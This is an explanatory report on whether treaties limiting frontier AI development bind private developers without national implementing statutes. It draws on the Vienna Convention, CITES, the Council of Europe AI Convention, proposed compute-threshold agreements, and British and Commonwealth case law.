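# Whether International Agreements on Frontier AI Need Domestic Legislation to Bind Developers

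## How an agreement between states reaches a company

International agreements on frontier AI are arrangements between governments about how companies may train, test and release the most capable AI models. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of these models. A company that trains models at or near the most advanced level is called a frontier developer. Frontier developers are not parties to AI treaties such as the Council of Europe's convention. Whether a treaty constrains a developer depends on the law of the country where the developer works, and countries differ a good deal in how treaties become part of their law.

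Suppose two countries join a treaty that bans anyone from training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation, and a developer in one of them then starts a training run above the limit. The developer may have broken no law, even though its government now has to answer to the other country. If national law contains no such limit, a prosecutor has no offence to charge, a regulator has no breach to punish, and a judge asked to stop the run must first find a rule that applies to the developer. The debate over domestic legislation is about how to make the treaty's limit bind developers, and whether that always requires a new statute.

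### What governments sign, and whom it binds

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement that sets the rules for making, applying and ending treaties. Its Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Under this definition, whether a document is a treaty doesn't depend on whether it is called an "accord", a "protocol" or something more solemn.

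Signing a treaty usually commits a state to little. It settles the text and shows that the government intends to go further. Between signing and ratifying, the state's main duty is not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention. The state takes on the treaty's duties by ratifying it, which Article 2 describes as the act by which a state establishes "on the international plane" its consent to be bound. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide written for the United States Congress, explains that two states usually exchange formal instruments of ratification, while the parties to a larger treaty deposit theirs with an agreed custodian. Some agreements bind on signature alone, depending on their text. Ratification does not take full effect until the treaty enters into force, which often happens only after a certain number of states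 have joined.

The words "on the international plane" limit the definition to a promise that a government makes to other governments by ratifying. The definition does not extend that promise to anyone living or doing business under that government.

In American usage, "treaty" normally means only an agreement that the President ratifies after two-thirds of the Senate has approved it. An international agreement that the President concludes without that vote is an executive agreement, and it binds the United States under international law just as a treaty does. Some executive agreements have the backing of an ordinary majority in both houses of Congress, while others rest on different authority. Mulligan notes that whether an executive agreement ranks with a federal statute depends on its type. Most US international commitments, counting non-binding ones, do not go through the Senate procedure.

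A non-binding commitment is a public undertaking that creates no legal obligation of its own. Governments make such commitments with one another, and these can create moral and political pressure, but they do not change existing legal powers. Companies make them too. If a developer promises to test its models before release and then does not, critics can cite the promise, but the promise alone creates no duty that a court could enforce.

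### How a treaty enters national law

Lawyers classify national legal systems as monist or dualist. In a monist system, a ratified treaty forms part of national law without a further statute. In a dualist system, it creates no domestic rights or duties until a statute, called implementing legislation, gives it effect. The United Kingdom is the standard example of a dualist country, and the Netherlands is a common example of a monist one.

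Legislatures often have a say in monist countries as well as dualist ones, but at an earlier point, before ratification. Verdier and Versteeg (2015), in *International Law in National Legal Systems*, count a country as monist even where the legislature has to approve a treaty before the government may ratify it. In their data, which cover 101 countries from 1815 to 2013, national systems became more likely to give treaties direct effect (to let people rely on them in court) and also steadily widened the categories of treaty that need the legislature's approval before ratification. In a monist country that requires this approval, one parliamentary vote can both permit ratification and allow the treaty to become part of national law.

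In a dualist country, ratifying a treaty and giving it effect in domestic law are separate steps, though they are easily confused. Since 2010 a British government has had to put most treaties before Parliament for 21 days before ratifying them, and the House of Commons can vote to block ratification. Cope, Verdier and Versteeg (2021), in *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law*, treat this as a borderline case of a binding approval requirement, because Parliament does not have to vote in favour. If Parliament does not block an AI treaty, the government may ratify it, but ratification does not change the legal duties of a developer in London. Changing them would take an Act of Parliament or the use of a power granted by an earlier Act.

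Even in monist systems, a judge can apply a treaty or clause directly only if it is self-executing, meaning fit for direct use in court. The Peace and Justice Initiative's *Self-executing treaties* gives two conditions. The clause must be aimed at the individuals who are to hold the right or bear the duty, in a form that national courts can enforce, and it must be precise enough to work without further national measures. If the limit on training reads "No person shall train a model above this threshold without a licence", it names an addressee and a prohibited act, though someone still has to set up the licensing office. A judge could not tell what a developer must do from "Each party shall take appropriate measures to prevent dangerous training", because that wording instructs governments. Clauses of the second kind bind the state internationally but, in the United States among other places,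 give courts nothing to enforce.

In 1928 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, gave an opinion on whether an agreement between states can give individuals rights without domestic legislation. Poland had taken over the railways of the Free City of Danzig, and an agreement between the two governments set the terms on which Danzig's railway officials passed into Polish service. When some of the officials sued for money under the agreement, Poland replied that it created duties only between the two governments, and that the officials had no rights under it because Poland had never put it into Polish law. The Court accepted the general rule that an international agreement cannot, as such, create rights and obligations for private individuals. But it held that states may intend otherwise and adopt definite rules for national courts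 to enforce, and it found that intention in the wording of the railway agreement.

The opinion accepts that treaties can create obligations for individuals as well as rights. However, the officials were claiming benefits from a state employer. The 1928 judges did not have to hold a private company to a treaty duty that no national statute contains, which is harder to ask of a court.

### An example from the wildlife trade

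The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) is a good example of the whole process because it is meant to change the behaviour of mostly private actors, such as collectors, dealers and shippers. Governments signed it in March 1973, and it entered into force in July 1975. It now has 185 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025), and covers more than 38,000 species.

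Take a dealer who tries to fly protected parrots out of a country without a permit. The dealer is not a party to CITES and cannot breach it. The customs officer who opens the crate cannot rely on the Convention alone either. CITES "does not take the place of national laws", as the Czech Environmental Inspectorate puts it, and the World Trade Organization likewise describes it as a set of minimum standards that national legislation has to complement before police and customs can enforce them. The CITES Secretariat's *National laws for implementation of the Convention* lists the minimum that each party's legislation has to provide:

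- power to designate the authorities that run the permit system and give scientific advice;
- a prohibition on trade that violates the Convention;
- penalties for that trade;
- power to confiscate the specimens.

Each item requires a good deal of drafting. *Implementing CITES in National Legislation*, a presentation by Flensborg for the Secretariat, explains that the law has to define the offences (such as trading without a valid permit or falsifying documents), set adequate penalties for them, and provide for permanent confiscation as opposed to temporary seizure. The law also has to keep pace when the parties amend their lists of protected species, preferably by updating automatically. An AI agreement would create the same difficulty for national law if its parties revised a computation threshold from time to time.

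The four requirements apply to monist and dualist parties alike. Article VIII of CITES obliges governments to penalise illegal trade but does not set a penalty, so even a judge in a thoroughly monist country could not use it to sentence the parrot dealer.

In the Secretariat's view, about a third of the parties still had inadequate laws in May 2025, almost fifty years after the treaty took effect. According to Flensborg's figures, it judged that legislation generally met the requirements in 119 of the 185 parties (64.3%), fell short on some of them in 46, and generally did not meet them in 19. The remaining party had only recently joined. The Secretariat rated the laws as written, so its ratings do not measure how much smuggling goes on in each country.

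CITES also suggests why the labels "monist" and "dualist" are of limited use. International law textbooks generally describe the two concepts and then criticise them as unhelpful, according to a survey of the field quoted by Cope and colleagues. Most countries mix the two. The United States applies some treaty clauses directly but needs legislation from Congress to apply others. Germany admits ratified treaties into its law but gives them the rank of an ordinary statute, so a later statute can override them. Verdier and Versteeg found that the vast majority of countries treat customary international law (rules that grow out of states' consistent practice and sense of legal obligation) as directly applicable, at least in principle. These include countries that require a statute for every treaty.

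Countries also rarely change these arrangements. Using data on 108 countries over nearly two hundred years, Cope and colleagues found that legal origins and colonial legacies still account for most of these choices, and that departures usually came with major political shifts. Governments negotiating an AI agreement should probably expect to work with their own and other countries' existing constitutions.

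### What a missing statute does

Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Article 27 bars a party from using its internal law to justify a failure to perform. A government therefore cannot excuse a breach by saying that parliament refused to pass the bill, or that its constitution left it no power over private laboratories. Under Article 46, a state can in rare cases dispute that it ever validly consented, because it joined in manifest violation of a fundamental internal rule about who may conclude treaties. That exception does not cover a state that merely fails to legislate after joining.

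Although the United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, its courts and executive branch treat it as reflecting customary law on many matters. But Mulligan also cites 2016 testimony to a Senate committee that the Senate does not share that view in important respects.

The treaty's wording determines when the breach occurs. If each party has promised to enact a prohibition by a certain date, a state that has not done so is in breach once the date passes. If each party has promised that no one on its territory will train above the limit, a state is in breach when a developer there does so. A promise to take "appropriate measures" leaves more room for dispute, but a government that has taken none will struggle to argue that it has complied.

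The International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to climate change in an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 (United Nations, 2025). The court said that a state may incur responsibility by, for example, failing to take "the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit emissions from private actors under its jurisdiction, in a passage reproduced in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025). The state is responsible for its own omission, and this reasoning does not make the emitting company a wrongdoer under international law. According to a University of Auckland commentary, the opinion contains relatively little about private actors, which keeps the focus on governments as the primary bearers of international obligations. Advisory opinions do not bind states, and the duties in question came from climate treaties and customary international law,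 so the passage is only guidance for an AI agreement.

A state's failure to carry out the agreement therefore changes very little for the company. Other parties can protest, demand performance or retaliate, but only against the state. Under CITES, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *What is CITES?*, a party that fails to implement the Convention adequately may face trade sanctions. A dealer in that country may lose a market as a result, but has no new legal duty. Article 27 prevents the government from using national law to excuse its failure, but the developer can still rely on national law. If officials try to stop a training run by citing only the treaty, the developer can answer that national law contains no such prohibition, and in a dualist country it will normally be right.

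### Being bound and behaving differently

Whether a developer is legally bound is a separate question from whether its conduct changes. A parrot dealer subject to an exemplary wildlife law may still smuggle birds because nobody inspects the crates. A developer with no legal duty may cancel a training run because the government is an important customer, because it has made a public promise, or because it expects a statute soon and does not want to prompt it.

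Showing that a developer is bound also takes different evidence from showing that an agreement changed its conduct. The first requires identifying a rule of national law that covers the developer and someone with the power to enforce it. The second requires knowing what the developer did and having some idea of what it would have done otherwise. If a company stays under a treaty limit it never planned to exceed, its compliance is almost no evidence that the treaty had an effect.

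There are four main positions on what is needed for an agreement to reach developers. The first is that only a new statute can place a legal duty on them. The second is that a ratified treaty can do so by itself, in countries where treaties become domestic law without a statute and where the treaty's clauses are precise enough. The third is that courts can largely give the agreement effect through consistent interpretation, the practice of reading an unclear national law, where possible, so that it agrees with the state's treaty obligations. The fourth is that existing government powers and companies' own pledges are together enough to make developers comply. This last position is largely about how developers behave, and the pledges could work even in a country where no developer owes any new legal duty.

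## What existing and proposed AI agreements require of states

The first binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is an organisation of European states that works on human rights and democracy and is separate from the European Union. The United States, Canada, Japan and several other non-member states joined the negotiations, but China did not. Most of the treaty's operative articles begin with "Each Party shall", and none imposes a duty on companies (Council of Europe, 2024).

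### A duty that existing law may already satisfy

The Convention's central duty, in Article 1, requires each party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to give effect to the treaty. The word "maintain" lets a government keep its existing laws and pass nothing new, provided those laws are sufficient. The Explanatory Report issued with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) confirms this reading, though it is a guide and not an authoritative interpretation. It also lists a wide range of acceptable measures, including official guidance, court decisions, industry agreements that support self-regulation, and steps with no legal force.

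The duties in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence are broad. Article 8, for example, requires each party to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risks. It does not specify which documents a developer must publish, when, or to whom, so it is not self-executing.

The Convention also relies on national law for supervision. Article 26 requires each party to have at least one independent body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance with the Convention's obligations "as given effect by the Parties". Such a body would mostly check compliance with rules that its own government had chosen. At the international level, each party reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Parties that disagree about the treaty must settle the matter by negotiation or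 other peaceful means. The Convention has no court of its own and sets no penalties.

### Private developers under the Convention

Under Article 3, a government's duties regarding a company's AI work depend on whom the company is working for. If a developer runs a ministry's system for deciding who qualifies for welfare payments, it is acting on behalf of a public authority, and the government must apply the Convention to that work in full. If the same developer sells a chatbot to the public, the government has a looser duty to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the Convention's purpose.

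For this second kind of activity, each party must declare whether it will meet the duty by applying the Convention's main principles and obligations to private companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". The Explanatory Report notes that the duty does not necessarily require additional legislation and that voluntary measures can count. A government could therefore ratify the Convention, rely largely on company pledges, and still claim to comply, as long as it could argue that the pledges addressed the risks. The Explanatory Report adds that governments choosing this option are expected to develop their approaches over time.

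The choice was controversial before the treaty was final. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had always considered that a binding AI treaty should cover private actors. It welcomed the draft but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as quoted in CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links the treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty.

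A more basic limitation for frontier developers is that the Convention contains no duties aimed at the most capable models. Its definition of an AI system covers everything from spam filters to frontier models, with no separate category based on computation or capability. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption will usually cover training runs. The Explanatory Report states that a system, once released, should in principle comply with the Convention, including in how it was designed and built, but this would do little to stop a dangerous training run while it was under way. The treaty also excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

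Article 16(4) comes closest to a ban, requiring each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI. A government that assessed this in good faith and decided against a ban would have complied. Article 16 also calls for measures that require testing before a system's first use, but only "where appropriate".

The parties could still adopt stricter rules for frontier models in a later protocol, since the preamble describes the Convention as a framework that further instruments may supplement. Amending the Convention itself would be slow, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

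### Who has joined, and how they plan to comply

The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories to its AI convention after Albania signed in June 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the EU. It recorded the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still showed no other ratification and no date of entry into force.

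The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. At least four more signatories therefore have to ratify, followed by a waiting period of a little over three months. If all four ratified in mid-December 2026, the Convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

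The EU has declared that it will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private companies through its AI Act, a regulation that binds companies directly. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, five weeks before the Convention opened for signature, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), which asked the member states to approve ratification, takes the Act as its starting point. Ratification by itself changed very little for a developer in Paris, because the Act had already set the relevant duties. The EU joined a treaty that its existing law could satisfy, so its example does not show that a treaty can cause a legislature to act.

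The register lists no declaration from the United Kingdom or the United States on how either would deal with private companies. Article 3 of the Convention lets a state make its declaration when it signs or when it ratifies, so both have put off the choice until ratification. Norway declared on signing that it would apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying them. Article 33 lets a federal state reserve the right to take on obligations only in line with its constitutional division of powers. The treaty would then bind the central government, which would have to encourage its states or provinces to act in the areas they control.

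When North Macedonia signed the Convention in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, welcomed the treaty's flexibility, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. His government planned to analyse the treaty and bring national law into line with it before ratifying.

### The talks between the United States and China

China has not signed the Convention, so any common rule for American and Chinese developers would have to come from elsewhere. The White House said that President Trump and President Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). It also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue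 amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims of the dialogue, which Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and alerting each other to serious incidents. All four are tasks for the two governments, but the last would depend partly on companies, since a government can share news of an accident in a private laboratory only if the laboratory reports it or officials find out some other way.

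The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

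An unwritten understanding of this kind probably falls outside the Vienna Convention's definition of a treaty. It also concerns armed forces, and a government can keep a promise about its own military by giving orders, without placing any duty on the companies that supply it.

As of late November 2026, the dialogue appeared to have produced no agreed text on how companies develop AI. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and that disputes over AI chips and export controls continued. The White House would also oppose a treaty that restricted developers. VOA quotes Trump as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

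### Treaties that researchers have proposed

Support for binding limits is stronger elsewhere. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution that included a call for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that MEPs took nuclear non-proliferation as their model. The resolution is a political request, but several groups of researchers have worked out what such an agreement could contain.

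*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023. Most would regulate training runs that use more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one basic step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The thresholds are powers of ten, such as 10^24 (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Supporters argue that more computation tends to produce a more capable model, and that computation requires physical chips, which officials can find and count.

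The starting thresholds in the reviewed proposals range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only an international laboratory could develop models, and a few add a third, above which nobody could. By comparison, the EU AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models with "systemic risk", and President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10^26 for its reporting requirements. A country that joined one of the stricter treaties could not rely on thresholds like these alone, because many of the runs the treaty covered would fall below them.

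Thresholds would also have to change, since better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. One proposed treaty would have its parties meet at least once a year to review them, and other researchers have suggested revisions as often as every couple of months. Few legislatures could amend a statute that quickly, so national law would probably have to adopt new thresholds automatically, as with the CITES lists.

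Scholefield and colleagues then propose their own treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty is conditional in that a developer could continue if the audits went well.

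Unlike a fixed limit, this design depends on somebody's judgement. The review notes that the UK's institute has acknowledged that tests of AI models cannot yet certify that a system is safe. Some researchers would make the developer produce positive evidence of safety, while others assume that officials will need to demonstrate danger before they intervene. Who bears the burden of proof could decide many cases in which the evidence is poor. An institute would also need legal authority over the company it wanted to stop, which it would not normally have if the company were in another country.

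*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter agreement. Its four main authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes superintelligent AI is likely to cause human extinction on the present course. They want to halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades, while people continue to use existing AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not yet exist.

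The proposal is an agreement between states, but it depends throughout on what governments do at home. For example, it relies on legal prohibitions to stop dangerous research, and on mandatory reporting, inspections and domestic law-enforcement agencies to help locate chips. If a developer refused to report its chips, its own country's officials would handle the refusal, and the outcome would depend on what power they had to compel it to report.

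### Three clauses as an example

The limits that Scher and colleagues propose on training and chips are specific enough to serve as an example agreement:

1. Nobody may train an AI model using more than 10^24 FLOP.
2. Anyone who trains a model using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval from the coalition's authorities, who monitor the training.
3. Nobody may keep a cluster of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility.

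The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and "equivalent" means that other chips are counted by their computing power relative to an H100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, while developing a frontier model takes thousands of them. The third clause would therefore cover many universities, cloud companies and smaller firms as well as frontier developers.

The first clause would have prohibited the training of well-known models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit, and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10^24, five times the limit. Both models have already been released and the clause would not make it illegal to keep using them, but neither company could lawfully train another model at that scale. Scher and colleagues describe many models only slightly above the limit as near the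 frontier rather than at it.

A rough calculation shows how the chip limit supports the other two. Nvidia rates an H100 at about 2×10^15 operations per second in a low-precision format that developers can use for training. At half that rate, 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only about a week to reach 10^22. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster would thus find it difficult to break the first clause but fairly easy to break the second, so officials would have to detect violations of the second by other means.

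The clauses make different demands on a legal system. The first is a plain prohibition, which a court could at least understand without further rules. The second depends on an authority that receives and decides applications, and on a duty for the developer to admit that authority's monitors. The third needs a method for comparing chips, a register of approved facilities and inspectors with a right of entry. All of them could also change after the agreement took effect, because under the proposal the thresholds would be adjustable and only a few governments would have to agree to change the terms.

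Negotiators would also have to decide whether the first clause should address developers or require governments to prohibit the training. Either wording would commit governments to much the same result.

These clauses are a useful test because they are precise, even for readers who don't agree that 10^24 is the right limit or that a halt is a good idea. If a legal route cannot bind a developer to a numerical limit, it is unlikely to bind one to a duty to take "appropriate measures".

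## The case that only a statute can bind developers

In a dualist country, a lawyer would first ask who made the 10^24 FLOP limit. British ministers negotiate and ratify treaties under the royal prerogative, the Crown's remaining powers, which ministers can use without a statute. Parliament makes and changes the law. If a ratified treaty could by itself put a duty on a developer, ministers could create a prohibition by agreeing it with a foreign government, even after the House of Commons had rejected a bill to do the same.

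In 1610 English judges held that the King could not change the law of the land by proclamation, and a treaty that by itself bound private people would work much like such a proclamation. The UK Supreme Court set out the modern version of this argument in *R (on the application of Miller and another)* (2017). Treaties take effect in international law, which no single country's law governs, and they create no rights or obligations in domestic law. Ministers can have such wide power over treaties only because treaties have no such domestic effect. The court said that this separation between treaties and domestic law, known as dualism, "exists to protect Parliament not ministers".

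### Four British cases

The doctrine's best-known early case is *The Parlement Belge*, decided in 1879. The owners of the steam tug *Daring* said that a Belgian mail steamer had run into their tug at anchor off Dover in February 1878. They asked the Admiralty court to arrest the steamer so that they could recover their losses. The Attorney General objected because a postal convention of 1876 required British ports to treat Belgian mail boats as warships, which a court could not arrest. Both sides agreed that the Queen had been entitled to make the convention and that no statute had confirmed it.

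The judge, Sir Robert Phillimore, first decided that a ship carrying passengers and freight as well as mail was not a warship under general international law. Only the convention could then protect the ship from the tug owners' suit, and he held that it could not. If the Crown could use diplomacy to take away their right to sue, he reasoned, it could give the same immunity to any number of foreign merchant ships or individuals. He admitted that this was hard on the Belgians, who had sent their ship to Dover relying on a promise, but he thought the two governments should settle the matter through diplomacy and compensation.

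Phillimore accepted that some treaties need no statute. For example, the Crown had given up important rights in naval warfare in the Declaration of Paris of 1856 without asking Parliament, and he saw no difficulty because the declaration did not affect private rights. The Court of Appeal reversed his order in 1880 on the ground of sovereign immunity, because the steamer belonged to a foreign sovereign, as the passage quoted in *The Parlement Belge* shows. It did not overturn his reasoning about treaties.

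A century later, a group of banks and metal brokers lost a great deal of money because of the same principle. The International Tin Council, which 23 states and the European Economic Community ran under a treaty, traded in London to support the price of tin. In October 1985 it announced that it could not pay its debts. One broker, J H Rayner, held an unpaid arbitration award of about £16 million and sued the member governments. The case is usually cited as *J H Rayner*, but one report is titled *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (House of Lords, 1989).

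The creditors lost because the only relevant domestic law, an order of 1972, gave the Council "the legal capacities of a body corporate", which made the debts the Council's own. An English court also had no power to enforce whatever the treaty or international law might require of the member states. Lord Templeman said that the government may "negotiate, conclude, construe, observe, breach, repudiate or terminate a treaty", while the courts enforce the laws Parliament makes. Lord Oliver added that individuals can have neither rights nor obligations under an unincorporated treaty (one that no statute has made part of domestic law). Lord Griffiths agreed with the result but regretted it, because he thought the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice".

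*Miller* concerned withdrawal from treaties. After the 2016 referendum, the government planned to use the prerogative to give notice that the United Kingdom was leaving the European Union. Parliament had passed an Act in 1972 that let EU law flow into domestic law, so leaving the EU treaties would remove rights that people already had in British courts. *Brexit Judgment*, a case note, records that the Supreme Court held by eight to three that ministers needed a statute before they could give notice. Parliament passed one within two months. If Parliament tied domestic law to an AI agreement as closely as the 1972 Act tied it to the EU treaties, a later government might need Parliament's permission to withdraw.

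The most recent of the four cases is *R (on the application of SC, CB and 8 children)* (2021). Two mothers and their children challenged a rule that limited child tax credit to two children per family. They relied partly on the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United Kingdom has ratified but Parliament has not incorporated into domestic law. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed their appeal, holding that domestic courts should not decide whether the United Kingdom has violated an unincorporated treaty. Masterman (2021), in *Reasserting/Reappraising Dualism*, calls the judgment "an unyielding defence" of formal dualism. Bicknell (2024), in *International Law in Human Rights Cases before the UK Courts*, argues that the court had been more open to such treaties only a few years earlier.

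In a 2015 case about a cap on welfare benefits, Lord Kerr argued in dissent that people should be able to enforce the children's convention directly against the government. If dualism exists to stop ministers from taking away people's rights, he saw little reason for it to protect ministers from a human rights treaty they had chosen to ratify. This is a serious criticism of the doctrine, but it does not support binding developers without a statute. The example agreement would restrict private companies, and the concern about ministers legislating by treaty is strongest when a treaty does that.

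None of the four cases involved a government trying to enforce a treaty duty against a company. Lord Oliver's remark about obligations therefore went further than the tin creditors' claim required. It would still be surprising if a British court let ministers impose a duty by treaty when it would not let them remove a tug owner's right to sue.

*Miller* does recognise two ways in which ministers' use of the prerogative can affect people at home. Some prerogative powers affect private rights by their nature, such as the power to destroy property in wartime. In other cases, a minister's act changes the facts to which an existing law applies. When the Crown extended British territorial waters in the 1960s, for example, unlicensed broadcasting from ships in the added area became a crime, because a statute already prohibited it within territorial waters. Ratifying an AI treaty could have a similar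 effect only if a statute already covered what the treaty prohibited.

### Why laying a treaty before Parliament is not enough

Parliament's part in ratification does not fully answer the objection that ministers would be legislating alone. The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* sets the 21-day procedure, counting only days when both Houses sit. If the Commons resolves against ratification, the minister can explain why it should go ahead anyway, which starts another 21 days, and the Commons can object again. An objection by the House of Lords alone only obliges the minister to give reasons, according to the entry *Treaty* in Parliament's procedural guide. In exceptional cases, a minister can ratify a treaty first and lay it before Parliament afterwards.

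The UK Parliament enacts nothing when it lets the 21 sitting days for objecting to a treaty pass under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, and its members cannot amend the treaty's text. Section 25 of the Act, like the Vienna Convention, defines ratification only as consent "as a matter of international law".

A parliamentary vote in favour would not bind developers either. A bill becomes an Act only when Parliament passes it, normally through both Houses, and the monarch assents. The Supreme Court noted in *Miller* that regulations are invalid if no statute authorises them, even when both Houses have approved them by resolution. A unanimous vote in both Houses to welcome the example agreement would be politically important, but a developer could still lawfully train above the limit.

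Parliament can agree in advance to let certain kinds of treaties into domestic law more quickly. Existing tax statutes, for example, let ministers bring tax treaties into effect by an Order in Council (a formal order that ministers make in the monarch's name), and the 2010 Act exempts those treaties from its requirements. No comparable statute exists for AI treaties.

### Canada, Australia and India

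All three countries inherited British dualism. They are also federations, so each has had to decide which legislature implements a treaty.

Canada's federal government can ratify a treaty that the federal Parliament cannot fully implement, and it then depends on the ten provincial legislatures to do the rest. In 1935 it ratified international labour conventions, and Parliament passed statutes on working hours, weekly rest and minimum wages to carry them out. The Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, struck the statutes down in the Labour Conventions case of 1937. It held that employment contracts were mostly a provincial matter under the constitution, and that a treaty about them did not bring them under federal jurisdiction.

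A ban on very large training runs would probably survive this rule, because criminal law is a federal subject in Canada. A licensing system would be more vulnerable. Quebec challenged the federal statute on assisted reproduction but did not contest its outright bans on practices such as human cloning. In 2010 a closely divided Supreme Court of Canada struck down much of the statute's regulatory and licensing scheme. By analogy, the first clause of the example agreement looks safer as federal law than the second. Ottawa could also argue that frontier AI is a matter of national concern, an argument the court accepted for carbon pricing in 2021.

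In Australia, the federal Parliament's power over "external affairs" largely removes the problem. In the leading case, the Tasmanian Dam case of 1983, Tasmania wanted to build a hydroelectric dam in a World Heritage-listed wilderness area, and the federal Parliament legislated to stop it. The High Court held by four to three that the Commonwealth could prohibit the dam to carry out its duties under the World Heritage Convention, even though it might otherwise have had no power over the subject. Such a law must be appropriate and adapted to carrying out the treaty, so Parliament could not use a narrow AI agreement to justify regulating software in general.

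India's constitution has the most explicit provision, Article 253, which lets Parliament legislate for any part of the country to implement any treaty, even on subjects that otherwise belong to the states. The article also covers decisions made at international conferences, so Parliament might be able to rely on a summit declaration that was not a treaty. The preamble to India's Environment (Protection) Act of 1986 refers to decisions taken at the 1972 Stockholm conference, which produced a non-binding declaration.

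The power is broad, but it still has to be exercised. In 2023 the Supreme Court of India ruled against Nestlé and other companies that claimed a lower tax rate under provisions in India's tax treaties. Although India had ratified the treaties, the court held that the companies could not have the lower rate until the government had issued a formal notification under the Income Tax Act.

Courts in Australia, Canada and India have given unincorporated treaties some indirect influence, as in *Teoh*, *Baker* and *Vishaka*, but that is different from ratification itself binding private companies.

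### Punishment, entry and money

One argument for a statute applies whether or not a state is dualist. Under Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a court may not convict someone of an act that was not a crime when they did it, and the law must be clear enough for people to foresee what it punishes. The crime can be one under national or international law, which allows courts to prosecute atrocities that a government had not outlawed. Training a large model is not a crime under international law, and a treaty in which governments promise to prevent it would not normally make it one.

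Even an established international crime may need a statute before national courts can punish it. In 2003, protesters broke into a British air base to obstruct preparations for the invasion of Iraq. They argued that they were trying to prevent the crime of aggression. In 2006, the House of Lords accepted that aggression was a crime under international law, but held that it was not a crime in English law, because only Parliament could now create new offences.

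Dutch courts apply treaties much more readily, but they reached a comparable result in 2001. Relatives of people killed in Suriname in 1982 wanted Dutch prosecutors to charge its former military ruler, Desi Bouterse, with torture. The Dutch statute implementing the torture convention dated from 1988, and the Dutch Supreme Court refused to apply it to earlier acts. This suggests that it would be hard to punish a developer in Amsterdam for a training run completed before a penal statute took effect.

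A government would need legal authority to inspect and license developers even if it never prosecuted anyone. In 1762 the King's messengers broke into the house of the writer John Entick and searched it under a warrant from a secretary of state. The court held in *Entick v Carrington* that they were trespassers, because no law authorised the warrant. An official who entered a data centre with only a treaty as authority would be in much the same position.

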